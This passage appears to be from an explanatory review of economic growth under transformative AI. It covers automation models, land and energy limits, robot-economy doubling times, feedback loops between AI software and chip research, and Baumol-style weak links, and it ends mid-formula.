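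Suppose a country has capital worth $1,000 billion and produces $300 billion a year. It saves 25 percent of its output, or $75 billion, and 5 percent of its capital, or $50 billion, wears out each year. Capital therefore grows by $25 billion, or 2.5 percent.

This growth can't last if the workforce and technology stay the same. In the production function above, with α at 0.4, doubling the capital to $2,000 billion raises output by only 32 percent, to $396 billion, because the same people must run twice as many machines. The country saves $99 billion but loses $100 billion of capital to wear, so growth has stopped. Rich countries have kept growing because better technology has made each worker more productive.

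### What changes when machines can do people's work

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, start with the extreme case in which machines can do any job that people do:

Y = AK + BL

In this equation, A is the yearly output of one unit of capital and B is the yearly output of one worker. Since machines can produce machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If K doubles, AK doubles too, so capital no longer has diminishing returns.

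When people save a fraction s of output and a fraction d of capital wears out, capital grows at the rate s(AK + BL)/K − d. As machines multiply, the workers' contribution to this rate, sBL/K, becomes negligible and the rate approaches sA − d.

| Output per unit of capital (A) | Saving rate (s) | Depreciation (d) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25 percent | 5 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 0.48 | 25 percent | 5 percent | 7 percent |
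| 1 | 25 percent | 10 percent | 15 percent |
| 1 | 40 percent | 10 percent | 30 percent |

The first row has the same figures as the country in the example, but growth no longer stops. With $2,000 billion of capital, the country produces $600 billion, saves $150 billion and loses $100 billion to wear, so capital still grows by 2.5 percent a year. That is below the recent growth rate of the world economy. At ordinary saving rates, full automation brings very high growth only if machines are also highly productive.

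Growth accelerates if the machines keep improving. If A starts at 0.3 and rises by 2 percent a year, growth in the first row increases from 2.5 percent to about 7 percent after 25 years and 15 percent after 50. Output remains finite at every date, so this isn't hyperbolic growth.

An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 is enough for capital to drive growth by itself in the long run, so machines don't have to be perfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek report that current estimates of this elasticity are no higher than 1.

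Full automation could also come without a sudden advance in AI if someone can build machines that do all work at some price. If wages rose by 2 percent a year and the cost of robots stayed the same, a robot that costs twice as much as a worker today would cost the same as a worker after 35 years.

### Growth with a fixed supply of land

Robots can build more robots, but they can't build more land. Trammell and Korinek add land, or any other input in fixed supply, and assume an elasticity of 1 between it and everything else. Long-run growth is then

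growth of output = g_A / (1 − capital share)

where g_A is the growth of total factor productivity. Better technology raises output, some of the added output becomes new capital, and that capital raises output again. The higher the capital share, the more each round adds to the next.

Today the capital share is about 33 percent, so productivity growth of 1 percent a year supports long-run growth of about 1.5 percent a year in output per worker. If machines did all the work and 5 percent of income went to land, the capital share would be 95 percent and the same productivity growth would support growth of 20 percent a year, about thirteen times as much.

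Reaching that rate could take a very long time. Suppose automated machines initially produce 0.3 units of output per unit of capital, with the saving and depreciation rates in the first row of the table. Output then grows by about 3.4 percent a year at first, 5 percent after 25 years and 7 percent after 50. If machines are highly productive from the start, growth is fast immediately and land slows it only gradually. Ten times as much capital on the same land would reduce output per unit of capital by about 11 percent.

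Land or another natural resource is a much stricter limit if machines can't easily substitute for it. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between machines and the resource is 0.5, and the resource initially accounts for 5 percent of costs. Without technology that saves the resource, output can never exceed 20 times its original level, however many machines the economy builds. By the time output has risen tenfold, the owners of the resource receive half of all income. In the long run, growth depends on how quickly people or machines find ways to use less of the resource per unit of output.

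Even that ceiling would leave room for decades of growth at 7 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek also point out that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income today and that their share isn't noticeably rising, as it would if they were already holding back growth.

### Estimates of how quickly a robot economy could double

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, estimates how quickly robots and factories could reproduce themselves. Its first method compares the capital in American manufacturing, about $5.4 trillion, with the value that manufacturing added in 2022, about $2.6 trillion. If factories invested all of that value in new factories, they would duplicate their entire capital in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this to about a year.

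Their figures imply annual output of about 0.48 per unit of capital. If manufacturers reinvested only 25 percent of that output and 10 percent of their capital wore out each year, capital would grow by 2 percent a year. The short doubling time depends on reinvesting nearly all output.

The second method estimates how soon a robot would earn back its price. Davidson and Hadshar assume a $100,000 humanoid that works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker. It would do work worth $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because a growing robot population would need new factories, then reduce it to about a year because AI would lower the cost of building robots. In the appendix, however, they conclude that doubling would at first take "a few years".

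The payback method is weak evidence because it values a robot's work at today's wages, which would probably fall if robots became plentiful. Its result also depends heavily on the robot's abilities. The $30,000 humanoid in the robotics example, working at half human speed with some supervision, would take about 16 months to earn back its price in a rich country.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses more detailed data. He starts with the American government's tables of what each industry buys from every other industry. He adds the equipment that each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then assumes that robots and computers replace all workers. From this he calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it made only what it needed to expand. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains the approach for general readers,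 and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives the calculations.

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Production methods of 2017, all output reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| The same, with some output consumed | 1.2 to 2.2 years |
| Production methods adapted to robots, all output reinvested | 4 to 8 months |

The first two rows come from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* and allow for construction delays and poorer ores. The third comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. Doubling in a year means growth of 100 percent, more than three times the rate economists usually call explosive.

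Getting started would take longer, because today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services and has few of the machines that build other machines. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation and another two to double again. He measures physical output, such as steel and electricity. The value of world output would probably grow more slowly, because goods that machines make in huge quantities would become cheap and count for less in the total.

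### Comparison with real factories and machine tools

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, gives growth rates for robot production. Between 2022 and 2025, production of robot arms was doubling about every eight years, and drone production every 2.7 years. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but from a very low base. To double the world's stock of five million industrial robots in one year, manufacturers would need to make more than eight times as many as factories installed in 2025.

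Present growth rates partly reflect limited demand, so they don't show how fast production could grow. During the Second World War, American production of fighter planes went from growing by 25 percent a year to nearly tripling every year. Denain and Rivière conclude that a similar surge in demand could reduce the doubling time for robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots to between 10 and 16 months. But wartime governments sped up production partly by converting car factories and moving workers from other industries. A whole economy can't double that way, because it has no other industries to draw on.

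Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, are needed to make most other machines. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, the American machine-tool industry could produce enough to pay for all its capital, including its suppliers' share, in about 29 days. But buyers wait weeks for standard machinery and more than a year for some specialised equipment. The 29-day estimate is based on the value of output, so it can't show whether the industry could make enough of the machines in shortest supply.

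Factories also take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, but Denain and Rivière put the usual time at 10 to 12 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. If every factory took two years to build, an economy that doubled every year would need three times as much capacity under construction as in operation. If construction took six months, it would need only about 0.4 times as much.

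Some components could hold up production for longer. Suppliers now make enough precision gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Readers of Binder's calculations suggested advanced computer chips as another bottleneck. He doubts this, but acknowledges that he has not studied chip production in detail.

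Doubling every year therefore looks like the fastest growth possible in theory, and construction times and shortages would probably stretch the doubling time to several years. Even an economy that doubled only every eight years, as production of robot arms does now, would grow by about 9 percent a year. Whether very high growth is possible therefore depends more on whether machines can do all the work than on whether a robot economy would double in one year or five.

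### Limits from energy and minerals

A robot economy could grow fastest on fossil fuels, but only for a short time. Building the capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's remaining oil reserves, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would do enormous damage to the climate.

Solar power avoids this problem but requires more capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that solar generation would take 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital, much longer than any other industry it lists. Switching to solar would lengthen the economy's shortest doubling time from about 7 months to 17. It also describes a simpler solar power design, with panels that last only a year, that could in theory reproduce itself within weeks. Some of the parts are not yet in large-scale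 production, and supplying about five times current world power use this way would require more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain.

Metals are less likely to stop growth. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. An economy ten times larger would have to mine ore containing about 0.15 percent copper, and would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. But mining is only about 1 percent of output, so higher mining costs have little effect on overall growth. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

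The supply of sunlight is a more distant limit. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. If energy use grew in step with output, it would take more than 120 years to match the rate of incoming sunlight at 7 percent growth a year, but only a little over 30 years at 30 percent. Growth at 30 percent would therefore have to slow within a few decades unless output per unit of energy rose greatly.

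### How much people would save

Full automation would raise the return on saving even if machines became no more productive. In the first example, output is 0.3 per unit of capital and the owners of capital receive 40 percent of it. After depreciation of 5 percent, they earn 7 percent a year. Once machines do all the work, the owners receive nearly all the output and earn almost 25 percent.

Economists usually predict the response with this equation:

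growth of consumption = (return on capital − impatience) / η

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how strongly they prefer to keep consumption steady over time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* cites estimates of η from about 1 to 2. With a return of 25 percent and impatience of 2 percent, consumption would grow 11.5 to 23 percent a year. To sustain that growth, people would have to save 55 to 93 percent of output, far more than the 25 percent in the table.

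Saving rates that high would be extraordinary, but even a rate of 50 percent would raise growth in the first row of the table from 2.5 to 10 percent. Very high growth could therefore come from greater saving as well as from better machines.

Trammell and Korinek review arguments for both higher and lower saving. People who live mainly on income from capital save a larger share of their income than wage earners do, so automation could raise saving by shifting income towards them. If retired people own most of the capital and prefer to spend it, saving could fall. Binder expects competition to keep investment high, because a country or company that consumed its output would soon fall behind one that reinvested it.

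A reader of Binder's series asked who would buy so much output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If people had the income to pay for it, that demand could support more than 30 years of growth at 7 percent, but only about nine years at 30 percent.

### The labour share and wages

When machines can do any job, the labour share is BL/(AK + BL), which falls towards zero as capital grows. Suppose workers produce 60 percent of output at first and machines 40 percent. If capital grows by 30 percent a year and workers' output stays the same, total output grows by 12 percent in the first year. After ten years, growth is close to 30 percent and the labour share has fallen to about 10 percent.

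Wages need not fall when labour's share of income does. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, wages stay where they are or grow at their old rate. If people remain somewhat better at certain tasks, wages can rise quickly, because each worker has far more machines to work with. But if robots are perfect substitutes and keep improving while the supply of land is fixed, wages fall towards zero, because people compete with ever more robots for the same land.

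Wages can also fall because investors buy robots instead of the equipment that makes workers productive. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models with α at 0.4, if robots become 3 percent more efficient each year, wages fall unless the technology that helps workers also improves by more than 2 percent a year.

The labour share could stay constant if machines could build machines by themselves but producing consumer goods still required people. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the consumer goods industries were exactly 1, capital growth of 30 percent a year would raise consumption by about 11 percent a year, and workers would keep their share of the income from consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek consider this a possible but special case.

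Economic data show little sign of these changes so far. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested for signs that computing was about to accelerate growth sharply and found that this was not near. Trammell and Korinek report that adding data up to 2025 gives the same result, and that the supply chains for robots and computers show little sign of production without workers.

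Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses a more direct measure, estimating how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital and how much to workers, including those who made the parts and materials. If almost all the money spent on robots went to owners of capital, robots would be close to building themselves. Trammell and Korinek warn, however, that such figures might show little sign in advance of a change that began with AI automating research.

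## Feedback between technologies: when several loops together make growth accelerate

AI that automates research could make growth accelerate long before machines can do all the work of building other machines. Better software helps engineers design better chips, better chips let developers run more automated researchers, and a richer economy can pay for more of both. Each loop may be too weak to sustain itself even when the combination is strong enough. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) calculate how strong the combination has to be. By "explosive" they mean growth whose rate keeps rising, which in their model is hyperbolic.

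### One technology that improves itself

The simplest case is AI software running on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which then improve the software further. Progress speeds up only if the returns to research, r, are above 1.

The exponents λ and β in the idea production function also determine how fast progress accelerates or slows. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With the earlier values of λ = 0.75 and β = 1.5, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes about 1.7 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the fourth takes nearly five years. If β is only 0.5, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 16 percent less time than the last. If the first again takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into about six years.

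### Two technologies that help each other

With chip research added, each technology can speed up the other:

growth of S = H^(φ_S) × S^(−β_S)

growth of H = S^(φ_H) × H^(−β_H)

S is software efficiency, and H is the amount of computation a dollar spent on chips buys. The exponent φ_S gives the effect of better hardware on the pace of software research, and φ_H gives the effect of better software on the pace of hardware research. Each β means the same as before. If either technology stopped improving, progress in the other would slow.

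In the long run, 1 percent better hardware raises software efficiency by φ_S/β_S percent, and 1 percent better software raises hardware by φ_H/β_H percent. Suppose the first ratio is 0.5 and the second is 3. A 1 percent improvement in chips then leads to 0.5 percent better software, which leads to a further 1.5 percent improvement in chips. The gain is larger after one trip around the loop, so growth accelerates. This happens whenever the product of the two ratios is above 1, or

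β_S β_H < φ_S φ_H

A technology with weak returns can therefore be part of an accelerating pair if the other has strong returns.

### Output that pays for research

Research also costs money, and a growing economy can spend more on it. In simplified form, AI research effort is the money spent on chips, times the computation that each dollar buys, times the efficiency of the software. If spending on chips rises in line with output, then

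growth of AI effort = growth of S + growth of H + growth of output

AI does only part of the research in each field, so 1 percent more AI effort raises total research effort in that field by f percent, where f is the automation share. The added research eventually improves the technology by r × f percent. In production, 1 percent more AI effort raises output by f_Y percent once firms have added matching equipment. Growth accelerates if these effects together raise AI effort by more than 1 percent.

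With the values that Davidson and colleagues use, the condition is

1·f_S + 5·f_H + 0.53·f_A + f_Y > 1

The four automation shares refer to software research, chip research, research in the rest of the economy, and production. The 0.53 is consistent with the r of about 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply, because higher productivity also leads firms to add capital, which multiplies the long-run effect by 1/0.6 when α is 0.4.

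| What AI automates | Sum |
|---|---|
| 10 percent of everything | 0.75 |
| About 13 percent of everything | 1.00 |
| 20 percent of everything | 1.51 |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 |
| All software research and 5 percent of everything else | 1.33 |
| 20 percent of chip research, nothing else | 1.00 |
| All research outside software and chips, nothing else | 0.53 |

Growth is constant when the sum is exactly 1. Automating software research alone therefore can't make growth accelerate, because the sum only reaches 1 even when 100 percent of that research is automated. When automation is uniform, chip research contributes two-thirds of the sum.

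The loops also amplify improvements when their strengths add up to less than 1. With a sum of 0.5, an outside improvement of 1 percent leads to a further 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent and so on, for a total of 2 percent. With a sum of 0.75, the total is 4 percent. An economy could therefore grow much faster without its growth rate rising forever.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives human population as a historical example of an accelerating loop. More people had more ideas about how to grow food, and more food supported more people. World population took about 140 years to double after 1760, 60 years to double again after 1900, and 40 years after 1960. Growth has since slowed because families have had fewer children. An equation fitted to the earlier doublings would not have predicted this slowdown.

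### The simulated dates

Davidson and colleagues also simulate how soon the model reaches its singularity. If all software research and 5 percent of everything else are automated, it takes about 6 years. If automation is uniform, it takes about 16 years at 15 percent and about 9 years at 20 percent. These results assume a given level of automation and do not predict when AI will reach it.

The dates depend on very favourable assumptions, including the simulations' implausibly high investment rates. Lower investment would delay the singularity but wouldn't change the condition for it, as long as investment remained a constant share of output.

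The baseline also has no bottlenecks. If AI does 5 percent of research tasks and its effort rises a thousandfold, total research effort rises by about 41 percent, and it can keep rising without limit as AI effort grows. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the same increase would raise the total by only about 5 percent, and further increases in AI effort could not add much more. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over more tasks quickly enough.

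The software coefficient of 1 comes from chess engines and computer vision, which may be poor guides to current language models. Forethought reports that the research group Epoch AI estimated 0.8 for computer chess and 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought considers anything from 0.5 to 2 reasonable for AI software today. The chip coefficient of 5 is also uncertain. According to Forethought, it includes every input to chip research, and it falls to about 3 if people's thinking is only 60 percent of those inputs.

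| Coefficients | Uniform automation needed | Sum with all software research and 5 percent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| As calibrated | 13 percent | 1.33 |
| Software 0.5 | 14 percent | 0.83 |
| Chips 3 | 18 percent | 1.23 |
| Both changes | 20 percent | 0.73 |

The uniform threshold changes little, but the six-year result disappears if the software coefficient is below about 0.67.

### How long each loop takes

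A singularity also requires the loops to run faster and faster without limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that feedback comes in rounds. Developers train a model, use it in research, and only then train a better one. If each round takes some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so output can't become infinite in that period, however large each improvement is.

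Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and then work twice as fast themselves. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, with the singularity arriving after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the model reaches that limit in less than four years. Computers then become 16 times as fast every year, which is still extraordinary growth but at a constant rate.

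Standard growth equations assume continuous feedback, so they predict a singularity whenever the growth rate keeps rising as a power of the technology's level. Ord finds that when each round of feedback takes time, accelerating growth without a singularity is the normal case. He thinks AI progress could plausibly speed up as machines replace people in research, then settle at a fast but constant rate, and finally level off near a physical or technical limit.

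The six-year date is therefore best read as an upper limit on how long the model can describe reality. If designing a chip, manufacturing it and using it in research took one year in total, the chip loop would complete only six cycles in that time.

### Software, chip design and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides the ways AI could improve AI into three loops. In the first, AI does the work of AI researchers. In the second, it does the research of chip designers and companies that develop manufacturing technology. In the third, AI and robots build and run the chip factories and do the mining and transport that supply them.

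| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance with the earlier loops added | Possible increase in AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50 percent | 50 percent | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to update factories and make the chips | 65 percent | 75 percent | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80 percent | 90 percent | A hundred-thousandfold |

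The percentages are rough judgements that assume full automation and ignore regulation and other human obstacles. The last column counts more efficient software as extra computing power, and for chip production it includes only energy available on Earth. Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the order shown, so the loops most likely to accelerate would start last and have the longest delays.

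These judgements are not independent evidence for the network model, because Forethought based its analysis on then-unpublished mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of the model's four authors. The analysis also adds the returns of the loops together, as the condition above does when all the automation shares are 100 percent.

Chip research has such a large coefficient because past research brought unusually large gains for the effort involved. Much of the work also takes place on computers, where AI can help engineers arrange circuits, simulate them and look for errors before a factory makes anything. Developing a new manufacturing process is harder to automate because it requires physical experiments. Forethought adds that much of the knowledge passes from experienced researchers to their apprentices, so AI developers have little written material to train models on.

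The chip coefficient is uncertain, as Forethought's adjustments to it show. Forethought starts from 5 and reduces it to 3 to count only people's thinking. It then doubles it to 6, because better chips also allow developers to train more capable models, and lowers it to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. With a coefficient of 4, automating just over a quarter of chip research would be enough by itself for acceleration. Yet Forethought gives only a 65 percent chance of acceleration even if AI does all of that research. Current chip designs may be close to fundamental limits, and an average over past decades can't show how abruptly returns would fall near them.

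A new chip design speeds up research only after factories have made enough of the chips. The industry's rapid growth currently shortens this delay. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, roughly 70 percent of capacity at any time is less than a year old. If the industry grew by only 10 percent a year, a better chip would take much longer to make up most of the capacity.

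### Robots, batteries and medicines in the network

Robotics, storage and biotechnology have no terms of their own in the calibrated condition. Each could be added as a term w × r × f, with its own returns to research (r) and automation share (f). The new number, w, is the percentage by which AI research effort rises when the technology improves by 1 percent. For software and chips, w is 1.

For batteries, w is probably small. Suppose they make up 2 percent of the cost of AI computing, so w is 0.02. Even with an r of 5 and half of battery research automated, the term would be only 0.05, as much as automating 1 percent of chip research would add. Cheap storage could matter more if an electricity shortage was preventing new data centres from opening, because each battery would then let developers use chips that would otherwise sit idle.

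Medicines affect AI research mainly through output. If they account for 2 percent of output, w is again about 0.02. Clinical trials take years, so this loop is also slow. Even a drug that is very valuable to patients can do almost nothing to speed up the next round of research.

Robots could make a much larger difference than batteries because they can raise the automation shares. If better robots took over another 10 percent of production tasks, f_Y would rise by 0.1 and so would the sum. If they also ran experiments in chip laboratories and raised f_H by 2 percentage points, that would add another 0.1 to the sum. These gains depend on robots working reliably enough to replace people, and evidence from factories does not yet show that they do.

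Nobody appears to have estimated w for robotics, batteries or medicines. The returns to research in robotics are also unknown, and the battery studies above divide past savings among causes but don't show how much more progress extra research would bring. There is also little direct evidence on how much a given improvement in AI raises total output, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

However, the link from output to research can work within one company. Better models bring in revenue or attract investors, and the developer spends the money on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues regard this loop as already active, though investors who expect future returns still fund more of the spending than revenue does. The loop could therefore speed up AI progress for years without a visible change in world output.

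### The strength of the software loop today

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the software loop can already sustain itself. They measure the ability of AI models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The strength of the loop is then the product of three numbers:

- the returns to research in AI software
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point
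- the number of index points gained from a given proportional improvement in software efficiency.

For the first, they assume that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives returns of 1. For the third, past data suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, or raises it by roughly 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

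The second number is the hardest to measure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very likely too high. In another survey, by the testing organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

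| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop (1 = self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2 percent | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4 percent | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9 percent | 0.56 |

To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive over this period. Even the highest row in the table probably overstates the loop's strength, because engineers report how much faster they do their own tasks, which are only part of research. But the average over 16 points would not show a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues believe each new point now adds more than earlier ones did.

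The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of yearly progress in software efficiency ranging from 1.5-fold for the initial training of small models to tenfold for all software improvements together. With tenfold progress and the same growth in research effort, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, so the 9 percent figure would be enough for acceleration. But research effort may also have grown faster recently, as developers run far more coding agents, and that would raise the threshold again. The calculation is a reasonable first estimate, but the opposite conclusion remains possible.

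It also leaves out AI's ability to choose promising experiments, a skill that researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at this skill. Better taste produces more progress from the same experimental computing, and the paper estimates that this effect doubles for every 4.6 points on the index, or about 16 percent per point. If experiments took half of research spending and AI directed all of them, better taste would add roughly 8 percentage points to the gain from each index point. That would lift the gain from 9 percent to above the 15 percent threshold, provided the engineers' survey didn't already include some of the same benefit. AI doesn't yet direct all experiments, so this estimate applies to a more automated laboratory than today's.

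*TasteVal* also puts its estimate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. This raises the share of simulations in which improving taste alone causes a singularity from 51 to 88 percent. The percentages show how sensitive the model is to the speed at which taste improves, but they are not the probability of a real singularity.

Rapid progress may require AI to become more efficient to run as well as more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the number of tasks that AI can do from the number of AI researchers that the available chips can run. Without gains in efficiency, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and in the paper's model a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth as ideas become harder to find. If efficiency improves but some tasks still need people, those people limit progress.

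An acceleration in software research might also fail to spread to most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad abilities that raise output. A computer can check within minutes or hours whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI can learn from millions of attempts. The results of managing a building site or choosing a drug target can't be checked that quickly. The network condition assumes that better software helps every sector to the extent that AI does the work there, so it would overstate growth if the improvements applied mainly to tasks whose results can be checked quickly.

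### What the laboratories report

AI developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them, all from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Reported figure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More code isn't the same as more progress |
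| Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 percent of comparisons in April 2026, against 50 percent for models from 2025 | Choosing between options is only part of research |
| The share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months | It measures how much AI the company uses, not what the AI achieves |

The 100-fold increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because a share can't exceed 100 percent, so this one must have started at 1 percent or less. The increase still suggests that OpenAI finds coding agents worth a growing part of its scarce computing. But if progress did not speed up in proportion, each unit of research effort was producing less.

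None of these figures measures f_S, the automation share in the condition. This is the fraction of software research that AI performs, with each task weighted by its importance to progress. An eightfold rise in code could accompany a low share if people still made every important decision, or a high share if AI ran whole projects. Estimating f_S would require developers to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances came from AI. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending on AI agents for research.

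Their comparison of test results shows the same unevenness. Leading models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often fail at complex debugging. Either result alone would be a misleading measure of how much research AI can do.

Forecasts cover a longer period than these measurements but are based on opinion. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI computing power, adjusted for better software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the lower ones because fully automating AI research would not necessarily accelerate progress.

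### Limits on parallel research

Once AI can do research, the number of researchers could rise very quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that AI computing power, including the gains from better software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers in a little more than a year, which matches the increase in chip researchers since the early 1970s that Bloom and colleagues measured. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that part of the tenfold growth comes from additional spending on hardware, so the increase at constant cost would be smaller.

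Eighteen times as many researchers may not be able to work usefully at the same time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers want to double its productivity. They have to identify, install and test improvements, then start again with what they have learned. They can't finish in ten minutes, however many of them there are. Better tools could shorten the process, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once.

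The idea production function allows for some duplication through the exponent λ, but it sets no upper limit on the rate of progress. If λ is 0.75, having 1,000 times as many researchers makes progress about 180 times as fast. Trammell instead limits useful research effort to the number of researchers available or the number that existing tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller. If those tools could coordinate only ten times as many researchers as today, the same thousandfold increase would make progress at most 5.6 times as fast, and 99 percent of the AI researchers would add nothing.

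AI research faces two such limits. Some calculations in an experiment have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one faster. Researchers also have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work. AI agents have an advantage here because they can share code and experimental records immediately, and a new agent doesn't need years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. After that, the limit would rise only as coordination tools improved and chips became faster.

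The effect on growth depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, research can accelerate as in the standard result. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology improves, research accelerates more gradually. In the least favourable case, automation raises the growth rate only once. Trammell argues that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so historical data are little help in predicting what would happen if researchers became plentiful.

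This makes the network condition incomplete even if all its coefficients are correct, because the returns to research were estimated from periods when the number of researchers grew much more slowly. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some team size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and run the test again to see how much that size changes.

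## Weak links: how unautomated tasks hold growth down

The limits on parallel research apply even if AI can do every research task. Weak links impose a different limit when machines do most of the work in an economy and people do the rest. A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output, however much other tasks improve.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it did in the composer's day, while making a factory product takes far less labour. Musicians' wages still have to rise roughly in line with factory wages, or people would leave the profession, so concerts become more expensive relative to goods. A growing share of spending and employment goes to activities whose productivity rises slowly, so overall growth falls. Economists call this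 Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose half of all workers make goods and half provide care, and people always want the two in equal amounts. Productivity rises by 5 percent a year in goods and not at all in care. Output grows by 2.5 percent a year at first. After 50 years, 92 percent of workers provide care and growth has fallen to 0.4 percent. Output can at most double, even if goods eventually need no workers.

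Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). As Bazzichi and colleagues summarise their analysis, AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas and lead to a singularity, but the sectors hardest to improve still hold growth down. Growth can accelerate without limit if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Full automation is necessary only when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. At an elasticity of 1, partial automation can be enough, as in the network condition without bottlenecks.

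Baumol's effect can also explain why automation has not pushed the capital share of income towards 100 percent. Each newly automated task raises the capital share. But as machines improve, the tasks they already do become cheaper and make up less of total spending, which lowers the capital share again.

A similar effect can protect jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Charles Jones (2026) discusses such weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and in his slides he attributes the growth in radiologists' jobs and pay to the many tasks they do besides reading scans.

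### Infinite productivity in some tasks

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti work out what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, total output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

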